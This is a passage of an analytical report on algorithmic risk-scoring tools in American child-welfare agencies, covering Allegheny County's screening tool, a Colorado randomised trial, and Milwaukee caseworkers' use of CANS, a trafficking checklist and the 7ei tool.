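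These are the workers' perceptions, and Kawakami and colleagues did not report the managers' side of the meetings. But other evidence suggests that the workers understood their managers correctly. In 2019, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services reported that supervisors followed the high-risk default in only about 61% of cases. It complained that the nudges produced little extra agreement with the model, and it was considering "a stronger approach" for very high and very low scores. Workers told Kawakami and colleagues that they disagreed with the tool less than before because they had grown used to it and given up hope of improving it.

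### Risk over two years and safety now

Call screeners and supervisors said they considered whether a child was safe at the moment, whereas the model predicts two years ahead. The designers chose the longer timeframe because they thought staff relied too much on the latest allegation, and they wanted the score to add what the family's history implied about the future. A deputy director of the department said in 2018 that getting screeners to trust such a score was "a process".

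Kawakami and colleagues found problems besides distrust of the score. Some workers thought a risk two years away should have no bearing on whether to send an investigator now. Others were willing to consider that risk but did not know how. Their training had not covered, for example, what to do with a mild allegation about a family with a high long-term risk.

One screener objected to what the tool predicts, which is whether a child will be removed from home. The screener argued that the county's involvement was bound to raise that risk, because "we're the only ones that can remove the children". The county responds that a judge orders the removal after hearing lawyers for the parents, the child and the county, so the outcome is reasonably independent of the agency. But a case rarely reaches a judge unless the agency has investigated the family first, so the outcome still depends partly on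 the agency. The same screener had understood that the tool would find families who might otherwise slip through the cracks, but it kept flagging families who were already "tripping on every single crack".

### Where the extra work fell

Supervisors write the reasons for overrides because they make the final decision. If the county still received about 11,750 discretionary reports a year, 24% of them fell under the high-risk protocol and supervisors overrode 39% of those, they would together write roughly 1,100 justifications a year, or three a day. That is far less typing than an English social worker did for a handful of initial assessments.

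The text box was also meant to collect comments on scores that looked wrong, but some workers stopped commenting. One supervisor usually received no acknowledgement and considered the writing a waste of time. Others got replies but found them dismissive or even hostile. "The input does not feel like a two-way street," one worker said, adding that the replies explained why the score was right after all.

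The county added the type of allegation to the model at the staff's request. It had originally left this out because it thought screeners could judge the allegation themselves, but it agreed to the change because this increased their confidence in the score. However, it did not make sure that staff knew about the change. At least four of the thirteen people interviewed were unsure whether the allegation affected the score, or thought it made little or no difference.

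Middling scores, between about 10 and 14, appeared in yellow with no explanation, and they didn't help a screener who was already unsure about a report decide either way. Supervisors complained that the yellow reports drove them crazy. Staff generally disregarded these scores but still had to produce them. They wanted the screen to show what had contributed to the number, and some wanted to remove a person or a fact and see how the score changed. Kawakami's fellow researchers later tested similar ideas with workers.

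Finally, decisions at the hotline create work for caseworkers. Some had complained to one supervisor about investigating reports that the supervisor had passed on only because of the high-risk protocol. The supervisor could not easily explain, because caseworkers are not allowed to see the score. This rule protects families from investigators who would arrive expecting the worst, but it also keeps investigators from knowing why they were sent. While the researchers watched, this supervisor screened out a report with a score of 13, partly to spare the caseworkers.

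One call screener estimated that the county would need at least 50% more caseworkers if staff always followed the tool. Staff did not always follow it. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reported in *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) that the share of discretionary reports leading to an investigation rose by only about two percentage points after the county introduced the tool and its accompanying policies. This figure does not capture the burden on a caseworker sent to investigate a truant teenager, but it suggests that the protocol mainly changed which families the county investigated and only slightly increased their number.

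### Help with uncertain cases

One call screener said "I hate it" and thought the tool should have no role at all. But all four supervisors and four of the nine screeners said they used the score when they were undecided or, in one case, short of time. One supervisor described having doubts about a report, then seeing a high score and feeling sure that the report needed investigating. Another found the tool useful for reports of physical discipline, where the right response is often unclear. This is close to how the county intended the tool to be used.

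Some also thought the score made decisions fairer. The screener who had objected to the prediction target said it was helpful when a caller reported a dirty house, because it was hard to tell concern for a child from disapproval of how other people live. Another, who had often been surprised by supervisors' decisions before the tool arrived, thought those decisions had since become a little more consistent.

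Workers' accounts of how they used the score were not always reliable. One call screener told the researchers that it had never led them to change a recommendation. The researchers then watched the same person decide against an investigation, run the tool, see a high score and recommend an investigation after all, saying "I have to recommend it". No rule required this, because the score was below the threshold for the high-risk protocol. The pressure that staff associated with the protocol seems to have affected scores it did not cover. One case is too few to tell how often this happens, but it may not be rare, since the researchers saw screeners make only seven scored recommendations. The reversal also weakens other workers' claims that they always made up their own minds.

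### What the county has done since

In a review of research on the tool, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) accepted the study's findings that screeners did not know what data went into the score, felt pressure to follow it and thought the county discounted their comments. The department attributed screeners' guesswork about the score to gaps in training and understanding, and did not mention that the county had limited the information on purpose. It also cited the study as evidence that staff used the tool with care, which is a fair reading of how they weighed the details of each case.

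The county then planned to build a training module for new staff on the science behind the tool and how the county uses it, and to give screeners individual feedback on overrides that seemed to have improved or weakened their decisions. It also planned to change how the score appears, perhaps by showing separate risks for several outcomes, and to evaluate the tool's effect on children's safety. The module and the feedback address two of the workers' main complaints, although staff who already felt watched may not welcome more comment on their overrides. The review did not propose an easier way for screeners to add what they knew about a family to the score.

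By then the county had also widened the low-risk protocol. In 2019 it covered reports that scored 10 or less if every child was at least 12. By April 2024 it covered reports that scored 12 or less if every child was at least 7, so the software recommended closing more reports without an investigation. Supervisors could still override either protocol, and the county said they did so regularly.

The tool was still in use in October 2026, ten years after its launch. On its web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services says that staff use the score alongside their experience to choose between an investigation, services and less intrusive support. The page does not mention the 2024 plans. It describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom helped design the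 tool, describe it as the risk of removal from home. This difference troubled the staff whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed, but a new call screener would not learn about it from the web page alone.

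## What measurements of child-protection scores show

Allegheny's call screeners and supervisors said that the score left out important facts, that they overrode it when it looked wrong, and that they sometimes gave in to it. Case records can show how often staff departed from the score and what happened to the children afterwards. Several research teams have analysed these records, and one has run a randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado.

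### When the scores were wrong

For a period after the Allegheny model's 2016 launch, a software fault made database queries return zero for records that existed, so part of a family's history could be left out of the score. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used the fault to run a test that would have been unethical to set up deliberately. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, they studied 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017 that the county was free to investigate or not. They compared the score staff saw with the score the model should have produced.

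Staff paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its launch, but chose different ones. Among reports whose correct score put them in the group the software marks for investigation by default, they investigated 58% before the launch and 71% after.

Call screeners and supervisors did not follow the score blindly either. They sent 66% of the reports that the screen marked for investigation to investigators, but only 57% of those it had marked by mistake. They were better at recognizing when the score was too low. Where the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they sent investigators to almost 60% of the families whose correct score was higher, and to around 30% of the rest. Investigators, who never see the score, then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores had been too low, and for only 15% of the others. So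 the call screeners and supervisors had mostly picked the right families.

This supports the workers' account of themselves, with two reservations. They still investigated most of the families whom the software had wrongly flagged, although some of those allegations may have warranted investigation anyway. They could also catch errors only because they had already read the family's records in the data warehouse, which were correct. That research is the slowest part of the job, and if the county cut it to save time, it would lose its protection against bad scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that these screeners had learned to read the records before the tool existed. Four of the nine whom Kawakami and colleagues met had not. The Hillman Foundation paid for the study.

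### Racial gaps, with and without the workers

A model trained on past cases may repeat any bias in them. In 2022 researchers mainly at Carnegie Mellon University compared the decisions Allegheny's staff had made with those the score alone would have produced. That April the county told them their data contained errors, including identification numbers that mixed up different children, and sent a new file. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports a full rerun on the new file, which cut the sample from 51,750 children to 35,697.

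| Share of children investigated, discretionary reports | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff using the tool, 2016–18 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Score alone, 2016–18 (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The bottom row assumes that the county investigates every child whom the tool rates as high risk, a wider group than its high-risk protocol covers. That group included 11,737 of the 17,292 Black children and 7,797 of the 15,596 white children. The gap in investigation rates would therefore be 17.9 points under the score alone, compared with 7.1 under the staff's decisions. The researchers attribute the 10.8-point difference to the workers.

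Some of those 10.8 points reflect the number of investigations. The hypothetical rule would have sent investigators to about 19,500 of these children, whereas staff chose about 15,400, and a rule that investigates more families can easily produce a larger gap in points. Ratios adjust for this difference. A Black child would have been 36% more likely than a white child to face an investigation under the score alone, compared with 16% under the staff's decisions. The workers therefore narrowed the gap relative to a policy the county has never adopted, but it barely changed from their own decisions before the tool.

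The correction also reversed one result. In the original analysis, the score alone was right for 51.0% of children and staff were right for 46.5%, judged by the events the tool was trained to predict. In the corrected analysis, the figures were 48.4% for the score and 50.4% for staff. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate. They also questioned the comparison itself, because workers are not trying to predict the same events as the tool.

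Other researchers have found larger changes over time. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites a comparison by Rittenhouse and colleagues that found the racial gap in investigations of the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 points to 1.8. The researchers used reports that the tool does not affect to estimate what would have changed anyway. They found smaller gaps across the range of scores, and the county puts the overall reduction in the investigation gap at 46%, far more than the table above implies. The table's before-and-after figures do not account for changes that would have happened without the tool, which may explain part of the difference. Two of the three researchers had helped to design the tool.

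### The evaluation that the county commissioned

The county hired two Stanford researchers to assess the launch. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) compared about 31,000 children reported before the launch with about 34,000 reported between December 2016 and May 2018. They mainly used an interrupted time series, which tests whether later figures depart from a projection of the earlier trend.

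The evaluators counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the investigator took further action or somebody reported the child again within 60 days. Accuracy on these decisions rose, but part of the gain faded, and it faded faster for Black children. A decision not to investigate counted as accurate if nobody reported the child again within 60 days. Accuracy on these decisions may have slipped slightly, mostly for children aged four to six. The county had stopped requiring a preliminary home visit for that age group around the same time, so the tool may not be responsible. Call screeners would quickly notice a weakness in this measure, because a report made in retaliation within the 60 days makes an earlier decision not to investigate count as inaccurate.

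Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince defined workload as the share of children whom the county investigated, so their workload findings are of little use for judging burden. That share had been falling, and the decline stopped when the tool was introduced. They did not measure how long it took to write up an override. They could compare the consistency of only 11 call screeners who had handled enough reports in both periods, and they found no significant change in how much the screeners differed from one another. The screener who told Kawakami and colleagues that decisions had become a little more consistent was talking about supervisors, whom this part of the evaluation did not compare.

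### A randomised trial in Colorado

None of these studies shows whether children were safer. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, come much closer with a trial in a large Colorado county, which the Allegheny County Department of Human Services identifies as Larimer County. The tool there, built by Rhema Vaithianathan's research centre in Auckland, also scores the risk of removal within two years from 1 to 20. But the agency uses it differently. Teams of about five people meet each weekday morning, read the report aloud, look up the score and discuss the case until they agree. They don't have to consult the score, and a high one doesn't trigger a default decision.

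From November 2020 to March 2022, the software randomly selected whether to show or withhold each household's score the first time the household appeared, and it kept that setting if somebody reported the family again. The trial covered 4,681 children. Grimon and Mills then matched the children to statewide hospital records, which neither the agency nor the developers control.

Children in the group without scores had about 17 hospital visits for injury per 100 children, compared with about 13 in the group with scores available, or 21% fewer. This evidence is only suggestive, because chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7 times in 100 if the tool had no effect. The evidence of less harm was slightly stronger for an index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse and neglect, with a chance of about 5 in 100. The share of children with the most extreme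 values on that index was about 0.6% with scores available and 1.5% without, although the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. They detected no effect on later reports or removals, but the trial was too small to detect even a large change in removals.

The teams achieved this without investigating more families or investigating high scorers more often. They seem to have chosen better within each level of risk. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, and on 6% when it had not. Teams with a score also wrote slightly more often in their meeting notes about siblings, custody and recent changes in the family, which may explain the difference. Grimon and Mills think the score spared the teams some of the work of piecing together a family's history and left them more attention for the new allegation. They can't rule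 out that any number on the screen would have had a similar effect.

Almost all the benefit came from difficult reports, such as the half or so whose notes recorded some uncertainty. That matches the accounts of the Allegheny workers who valued the score mainly when they were undecided.

The trial is also relevant to Allegheny's high-risk protocol. When teams worked without the tool, the children with a score of 20 whom they decided not to investigate later suffered far more harm than average. With the tool, children not investigated at that score did only slightly worse than average. Grimon and Mills infer that compulsory investigation of high scorers would have added little, because teams with the tool were already finding the children who needed it. The estimate comes from a small group of children, but it weakens the case for pressing staff to agree with the score.

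The results on race are much less certain. Only 170 of the children were Black. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant reduction in group differences in harm, but the February 2026 version attributes that result to a software error and says the reductions are not statistically distinguishable from zero. The county's 2024 review, citing the trial's 2022 draft, reports a 56% cut in the Black–white gap in injury hospitalisations without a margin of error.

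Princeton University's Center for Health and Wellbeing funded the trial. Vaithianathan's centre supplied the scores and the record of each family's assigned group, so the evaluators depended on the developers for part of their data. But they had registered the trial in advance and took their main outcomes from hospitals.

### What the teams said about the score

Farley, Loper and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies*, interviewed 26 caseworkers, supervisors and leaders at two American county agencies where teams decide together. They then checked their findings in focus groups with 39 people, including some of the tool's developers and evaluators. Supervisors in particular valued the score as extra information and a form of accountability. But staff also described technical faults, poor understanding of how the score worked, scores that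 fitted neither the allegation nor the law, and difficulty using the tool in group decisions and research studies.

These could be the workers who took part in the Larimer trial, but Farley and colleagues do not name the workers' agencies. Douglas County, also in Colorado, ran a trial of another of Vaithianathan's tools (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County*, 2019). The complaints about trial conditions therefore cannot be assumed to refer to the Larimer trial.

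Douglas County also let researchers film its meetings. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of discussions of 207 reports, some of which went to teams that could see the score. The researchers had no part in developing the tool. Team members guessed the score before looking, as Allegheny's screeners did, and had the same trouble with middling numbers. "That's a very neutral number for me," one said of a 12. When they disagreed with the score, they usually discounted it, saying that it gave too much weight to old history or could not account for a family already seeing a counsellor. A high score changed the decision in only two cases. Reports that arrived after 5 p.m. sometimes had no score because the software ran once a day.

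Few American agencies could supply further evidence. StateScoop reports that 21 state and local agencies attended a federal meeting to encourage the use of such models, and that only four of them had counties using one. Vaithianathan has helped build the tools in Allegheny, Larimer and Douglas, so good results from these places may not carry over to tools by other developers.

### Fewer injuries and the same complaints

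In its 2024 review, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services contrasts the "actual effects" of such tools with their "perceived effects" and hopes to bring the two closer together. It argues, mainly from the studies above, that the tool improves decisions and reduces racial gaps. It classes the call screeners' complaints as perceptions, along with the fears of parents and lawyers that the tool entrenches racism.

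Records can test some of these claims, such as whether the racial gap has grown since 2016, and on present evidence it has not. But the call screeners were mostly describing their own working conditions, and data on removals cannot show whether a supervisor felt watched. The county also accepts that screeners did not know what went into the score, so they can hardly have been wrong that the tool was hard to understand.

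Children can be safer while workers are overburdened, because the benefits go to the children and the extra work falls on the staff. In the Colorado trial there were about three or four fewer injury visits for every 100 children whose score the team could see, a difference that a team member who handles a few reports on some mornings could not notice. The teams had no access to medical records, and a hospital visit that never happens leaves nothing to remember. Workers do remember looking up the score, getting a baffling 12, and the morning when the score would not load, which happened for 11% of the children whose scores the teams were supposed to see. If the Douglas transcripts are typical, the score also agrees with the team, or adds no information, in the great majority of cases. A tool that changes one decision in fifty could therefore prevent serious injuries and still look useless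 to most of the people who consult it.

The studies have barely measured how much work the tools add for staff. Grimon and Mills found no significant change in how long teams discussed a report, but their comparison leaves out the time it takes to use the tool, because staff in both groups had to open it and record the result, even when the result was "No Score". Their cost-benefit estimate includes about $280,000 for the tool over two years but no separate sum for workers' hours. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, a separate randomised trial in Douglas County found that the tool saved teams around 5% of the roughly 12 minutes they spent on each report, or little more than half a minute. Neither county made supervisors justify overrides in writing, the task Allegheny's supervisors resented most, so neither result covers it. Measuring that work would require logging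 hours in Allegheny itself, including those of caseworkers sent out under the protocol.

The most recent study raises a problem for agencies that want to keep such tools voluntary. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026), partly funded by Stanford Law School, examined a large county in the western United States where, for technical reasons, teams could see scores in morning meetings but not in the afternoon. In about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, the researchers found that access to the score led teams to investigate somewhat fewer low-risk reports and to handle more of the remaining ones informally. It made no difference to high-risk reports, and the effects faded with time, even though teams consulted the score more often. The evidence is weaker than a trial's because the researchers could not tell morning from afternoon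 meetings before the launch, and the morning teams dealt with a somewhat different mix of reports.

Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies might counter the fading by presuming that every high-scoring report needs an investigation and requiring a written reason from any team that disagrees. Gibbs, Loper and colleagues also stress, in *Implementing Algorithmic Decision-Making Tools in Child Welfare Systems*, that these tools depend on consistent use by frontline staff. But Allegheny already has more or less this presumption, with written reasons required, and staff still departed from the default about a third of the time in the records that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied.

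## Three tools at a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest

Allegheny's supervisors could override a score if they wrote down why, whereas caseworkers in Milwaukee, Wisconsin, often changed the answers that produced a score they disagreed with. Devansh Saxena, Shion Guha and their colleagues studied the Milwaukee caseworkers for two years. Because the same staff used several decision tools side by side, the fieldwork helps explain why they resented one and defended another, although both added to their work.

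### The agency and the fieldwork

SaintA, the Milwaukee agency, is a private non-profit under contract to Wisconsin's Department of Children and Families (DCF). The department investigates reports of abuse and neglect and passes confirmed cases to SaintA, which was serving about 900 families and 1,300 children at the time. SaintA's staff arrange foster care, parenting classes and family visits, and try to find each child in care a permanent home with the parents, a guardian or an adoptive family. A court makes the final decision. Under federal law, the state generally has to begin ending the parents' legal rights once a child has spent 15 of the past 22 months in foster care.

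Saxena attended 55 staff meetings between August 2019 and March 2020 and also interviewed 20 staff. Saxena et al. describe 15 of the meetings as 90-minute planning meetings held in a case's first 45 days, and the other 40 as hour-long consultations about what is keeping a child from a permanent home. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* raises the total to 80 meetings, with 25 planning meetings and 55 consultations. It also draws on 20 interviews, and the interviewees' jobs and years of experience match those in the earlier paper, so they are almost certainly the same people. Because the two papers draw on largely the same evidence, they do not independently confirm each other.

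Only two of the 20 interviewees were case managers, the workers who visit families. Most case managers leave within two years, so the researchers sought out more experienced staff: eight supervisors, six people who ran or supervised the consultations, two data specialists, a therapist and a programme director. The supervisors had all been case managers, but the interviews mostly record the views of people who were not in front-line roles at the time.

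### A needs assessment that sets foster parents' pay

The Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths assessment (CANS) has 104 items covering eight areas of a child's life. John Lyons designed it to give the people around a child a shared description of the child's needs. In Wisconsin, a caseworker completes it within 30 days of a child entering care or moving to a new home, and again every six months. The caseworker rates each item from 0 to 3 by comparing the child's behaviour over the previous 30 days with that of others of a similar age.

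The software uses these ratings to recommend mental-health services and a level of foster home from 1 to 5, where foster parents at higher levels have more training. The software also calculates part of what the state pays foster parents. According to Florence County, also in Wisconsin, a basic monthly rate covers ordinary costs such as food and clothing, and a supplement covers needs beyond what is normal for the child's age. According to the Wisconsin DCF sheet *Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS)*, the software adds up the items rated 2 or 3 from a particular list and multiplies the total by a set rate, so changing one of those answers from 1 to 2 raises the foster parent's payment.

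Saxena et al. describe these uses as a re-appropriation of a tool that Lyons meant for communication. This is only partly fair to the state. The Wisconsin Legislature's *Summary of proposed rule* cites a law that required the department to choose a standard tool for assessing children's needs, setting their level of care and placing them in a suitable home. The department then adapted CANS with Lyons's help. Using CANS to set payments causes more trouble than the other uses because foster parents supply many of the answers and have a financial interest in them.

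Twelve of the 20 interviewees said the first CANS assessment was the most useful, because it gave them a baseline and helped them avoid placing a troubled child with untrained foster parents. But 17 knew CANS as the tool that set foster parents' payment rate, and 18 were frustrated by how little room it left for their judgement. One had heard a foster parent describe a child as "more like a $1600 kid".

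They also said that CANS missed case context, particularly a child's relationships. One consultant recalled a boy who withdrew completely in the five-bedroom house of well-off foster parents. Staff moved him to his aunt's two-bedroom home in Chicago, where he lived with five other children and thrived. A therapist worried about staff comparing scores over time. Children often behave worse when they start therapy because they are beginning to face what happened to them, but on the form this looks like deterioration.

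### How workers adjusted the answers

Eighteen interviewees said that caseworkers raised children's ratings to get foster parents more money. New staff learned from colleagues how to do this without attracting attention. Caseworkers did it mainly to keep children in their current homes. The basic rate was low, good foster homes were scarce, and several foster parents had given notice because they could not afford to continue. A child who moves repeatedly may struggle to form lasting relationships, so a caseworker could reasonably think an inflated rating was less harmful than another move.

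Some foster parents also pushed for higher payments. A supervisor said that if they had received $1,500 a month for a previous child, they treated this as their standard rate and demanded it for the next one. The formula discouraged good care, because a foster parent who took a child to therapy and helped the child settle could expect a lower payment six months later.

The state had tried to guard against one-sided answers with a rule, published on Justia, that the assessor should review the child's record and gather information from the child, the family, the foster parents and the professionals involved. Staff told Saxena that a proper assessment could take hours, and that with their caseloads they usually spoke only to the foster parents. The agency also judged caseworkers each year partly on whether they submitted assessments on time. Staff had a legitimate way to seek more money, by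 requesting an exceptional payment, but one supervisor admitted that hardly anybody thought of this until the day before the assessment was due.

The shortage of placements also led staff to adjust ratings for reasons other than pay. The software might recommend a residential centre for a child with severe needs when no centre had a place. Staff then changed the ratings until the recommendation matched an available home, even if that home could not meet the child's needs.

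These changes had drawbacks for children. High ratings also lead to services, and 12 interviewees recognised that some children were sent to therapy they did not need. A case manager described therapists asking a child why he was so sad, when he was not. The ratings also stayed in the state's records, where managers used them to judge whether children were improving.

Nobody has measured how much the ratings moved. The evidence comes from the interviews, Saxena's observations and several cases of continually rising payments that the data specialists showed the researchers. Some of those children may really have got worse. SaintA could not easily check, because it recorded its cases in the state's system and could not download the data for analysis. Caseworkers also do not always exaggerate. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* cites an earlier study in which they were much less likely than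 therapists to record mental-health needs. Therapists were paid to treat those needs, whereas caseworkers had to find somebody to treat them.

### Repair work

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* calls some of this activity repair work. In the clearest example, a foster child became severely depressed every year around the holidays, and one of the foster parents had to leave work to provide full-time care. CANS covered only the previous 30 days, so an autumn assessment showed the child doing well and set the payment accordingly. Staff knew the depression would return and raised the scores in advance.

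This created extra work that is easy to overlook. A caseworker had to remember the pattern, figure out which answers would produce an adequate payment and enter them in a form that had no place for the real reason. The next caseworker to open the record would find symptoms that the child did not have on that date.

Staff disagreed about whether this was wrong. Eight interviewees saw nothing unethical or unsound in the resulting decisions. The programme director denied that caseworkers were gaming CANS and said the tool was like any other policy, which staff "bend... however necessary to make it work for the people". The Boston housing staff Lipsky described also bent the rules, but to help applicants they favoured.

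"Repair" fairly describes what staff did for the depressed child, but it fits less well when a caseworker gives in to a foster parent who wants the usual $1,500. Both adjustments look the same in the data, and they make a child's payment depend partly on how hard the foster parent argues and how well the caseworker knows the form. A foster parent who does not complain may receive less than one who does, even when looking after a child with greater needs.

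### A checklist for sex trafficking

State policy also requires staff to complete a trafficking checklist for foster children over ten. Saxena et al. call it the Anti Sex-Trafficking Response tool. Its warning signs include unexplained money, clothes or electronics, and a refusal to talk about an older partner. The checklist appears to be the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Wisconsin Child Sex Trafficking and Exploitation Indicator and Response Guide*, which also lists unusual tattoos.

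The checklist groups signs as "at-risk", "high-risk" or "confirmed". If staff tick one or two at-risk signs, they continue to monitor the child themselves. If they tick three, or any sign from the other two groups, they must refer the child to a specialist unit, the Human Anti-Trafficking Response Team. The child then gets a new case manager from that unit.

Many interviewees liked the list but disliked the compulsory referral. Fourteen thought the list taught new caseworkers what to look for, and a supervisor with 19 years' experience said that nobody thought about trafficking when she started. But 15 said that a child could show the signs without being trafficked. One case manager had spent a long time winning the trust of a teenager with a steady boyfriend, and colleagues then asked whether the boyfriend was her pimp. Another team had to refer a 12-year-old boy it had known for years,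 although it attributed his behaviour to earlier sexual abuse.

The specialist unit received no extra staff to handle these referrals. One of its supervisors complained of "an influx of calls that don't need to be called", which left less time for children in serious danger.

The case against automatic referral is weaker than the complaints suggest. Saxena et al. did not report how many referrals the unit received or how many turned out to involve trafficking. The staff were sure that they knew these children, but a confident team can also miss things. The state had introduced the checklist to get earlier warning, and a child who has been sexually abused may also be more vulnerable to trafficking. The interviews do show that a referred child lost a familiar caseworker even when the concern was slight. The checklist offered no intermediate option, such as phoning the specialists while the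 original caseworker kept the case.

### 7ei, a score the team discusses

SaintA developed the Seven Essential Ingredients tool (7ei) itself. It is based on trauma-informed care, an approach that looks for past harm behind a person's present behaviour. A team discusses and scores seven subjects:

- what has happened to the child (which the tool calls prevalence)
- how those events affect the child now (impact)
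- whether the carers understand the connection (perspective shift)
- what triggers the child's distress and what helps (regulation)
- the child's relationships
- the child's sense of identity and belonging (reasons to be)
- whether the carers have enough support (caregiver capacity)

The result is seven separate scores and a plan. If a child's score for regulation falls, for example, a supervisor arranges a consultation with a clinical specialist and the team agrees on what to do. Managers did not combine the scores into one number because they thought staff would be more likely to manipulate it. No payment, placement or compulsory referral depends on the scores, so nobody in the meeting gains from changing them.

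Staff used 7ei in all 55 meetings that Saxena et al. describe. They concentrated on what had happened to the child and its effects when the child had recently entered care, and spent longer on what triggered distress and what gave the child a sense of belonging when the child had already moved several times. Their plans often involved the whole family and could be as simple as having a picnic or playing a sport, instead of another referral to therapy.

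Eleven of the 20 interviewees said that 7ei added tasks to an already heavy workload, and 13 were frustrated that they still had to use CANS because the state did not recognise 7ei. Most interviewees valued 7ei anyway, and 17 appreciated that it prompted discussion and ideas.

The work 7ei required also helped case managers, who were often recent graduates. They spent the meeting with experienced colleagues and left with a plan they could carry out. One said that 7ei helped guide their thinking "but doesn't tell me what to do", and was glad not to have to make the decisions alone. SaintA also trained only one person in each team in the scoring rules, so the others could concentrate on the conversation. CANS, by contrast, took hours to do properly, and staff mainly noticed the resulting payment.

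Some of the goodwill towards the tool comes from the programme around it. SaintA provided continuing training, specialist supervision and advice from Bruce Perry, a nationally known expert on trauma. A $450,000 grant from the Greater Milwaukee Foundation helped it introduce and evaluate the programme, according to SaintA's *Trauma Informed Care Positively Impacts Child Welfare Outcomes* (2022). An agency that adopted the seven headings without the training and supervision might only be giving its workers another form to fill in.

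Staff also believed that 7ei worked and often cited "the study" as proof, although only the programme director could find a copy. The study, *Trauma-responsive child welfare services* (Topitzes, Grove and colleagues, 2019), followed 598 children. SaintA had arranged the project, with an evaluator from the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. Two teams used the full programme from 2013 to 2016, while two others used more general trauma-informed methods. In the programme teams, 30% of children returned to their parents, compared with 20% in the other teams. Guardianship rose from 6% to 14% and adoption from 4% to 14%.

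Those are large differences, but the researchers did not assign children to teams at random, and they tested the training, supervision and meetings together with the scoring tool. Topitzes and colleagues also found no improvement in child safety, which SaintA left out of its list of main findings. The study supports the staff's belief in the programme as a whole, but it cannot show that filling in the seven scores helped.

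### The ADMAPS framework

Saxena et al. explain the contrast between the tools with a framework that they call Algorithmic Decision-Making Adapted for the Public Sector (ADMAPS). It has three elements, each with three parts:

- Human discretion covers professional expertise, value judgements and the rules of thumb that workers develop through experience.
- Bureaucratic processes cover resources, administration and training, and law and policy.
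- Algorithmic decision-making covers the data a tool uses, the kind of support it offers and how uncertain its results are.

The researchers went through the interviews and recorded whether people described a good or bad effect on each part. Some people described both.

| Share of 20 interviewees describing a good or bad effect | CANS | Trafficking checklist | 7ei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional expertise | 80% bad | 70% good | 85% good |
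| Value judgements | 75% bad | 75% bad | 70% good |
| Relevant data | 70% bad | 65% good, 75% bad | 90% good |
| Kind of support | 90% bad | 75% bad | 85% good |
| Resources | 40% good, 70% bad | 60% bad | 60% good |
| Administration and training | 40% good, 80% bad | 65% good, 60% bad | 75% good, 55% bad |
| Law and policy | 80% good | 60% good | 65% bad |

The percentages are approximate, since some do not match the head counts beside them. In one place the paper gives 80% as 18 people out of 20. The bottom row is also misleading at first, because CANS does well there due to a legal requirement that staff complained about.

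The framework is most useful for showing how a change in one element affects the others. Wisconsin had a bureaucratic need to pay foster parents consistently, and CANS gave it one number. Caseworkers had no discretion over the result, so they used their discretion when answering the questions. With the trafficking checklist, the state removed discretion over referrals without giving the specialists more resources. SaintA designed 7ei around the staff, supervision and meetings it already had or was willing to pay for.

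Saxena et al. attribute much of the difference to CANS being "predictive" and 7ei "prescriptive", meaning that CANS gives an answer while 7ei supports a discussion. A fourth tool at the agency, the Legal Permanency Status tool, suggests that this distinction doesn't fully explain the difference. The state also required this tool, and in each consultation the team used it to rate a child's current placement as good, fair or poor. It predicted nothing and left room for opinion, yet staff were indifferent to it. In 35 of the 40 consultations they filled it in near the end as a formality. A placement could become "good" because a court had set a hearing date, and the court decided what happened next. 7ei also lost some of its value when lawyers opposed a family's reunion because of the parents' past. Staff seem to have valued a tool when they could act on what it showed.

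ADMAPS works better as a checklist than as a theory. It has nine parts, each of which can be good, bad or both, so it could describe almost any tool after the event. The researchers say that the case study validates it, but a stronger test would be to use it to predict how staff would react to a new tool before the agency introduced it.

### Comparing scores with caseworkers' notes

CANS ratings were unreliable partly because money depended on them. Other scores can conflict with what a caseworker knows even without that pressure. In *Designing Human-Centered Algorithms for the Public Sector*, Saxena (2023) presents the Milwaukee fieldwork as half of a doctoral project. The other half examined caseworkers' notes about families.

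In *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (2022), Saxena, Guha and two co-authors compared such notes with scores. They used older records from Washington State, where investigators completed the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, a form that more than 30 states have adopted. Researchers on an earlier project had read the notes for 2,000 cases and coded their contents numerically, so Saxena's team could check whether the notes and the form agreed.

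The notes and the form often disagreed, even though the same caseworker had normally written both. The form recorded no risk in 31.5% of cases where the notes described an unsafe home, 27% where they described economic hardship and 23% where they described a lack of basic resources. Conversely, the form showed at least moderate risk in 45% of cases where the notes indicated no concern about a child's ability to protect themselves.

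These are not error rates, because nobody knows which record was right and the two may date from different days. A caseworker might rate a case of sexual abuse as high risk on the form but explain in the notes that the child was no longer in danger because the mother had thrown the abuser out. A model trained only on the form would learn the rating without the explanation.

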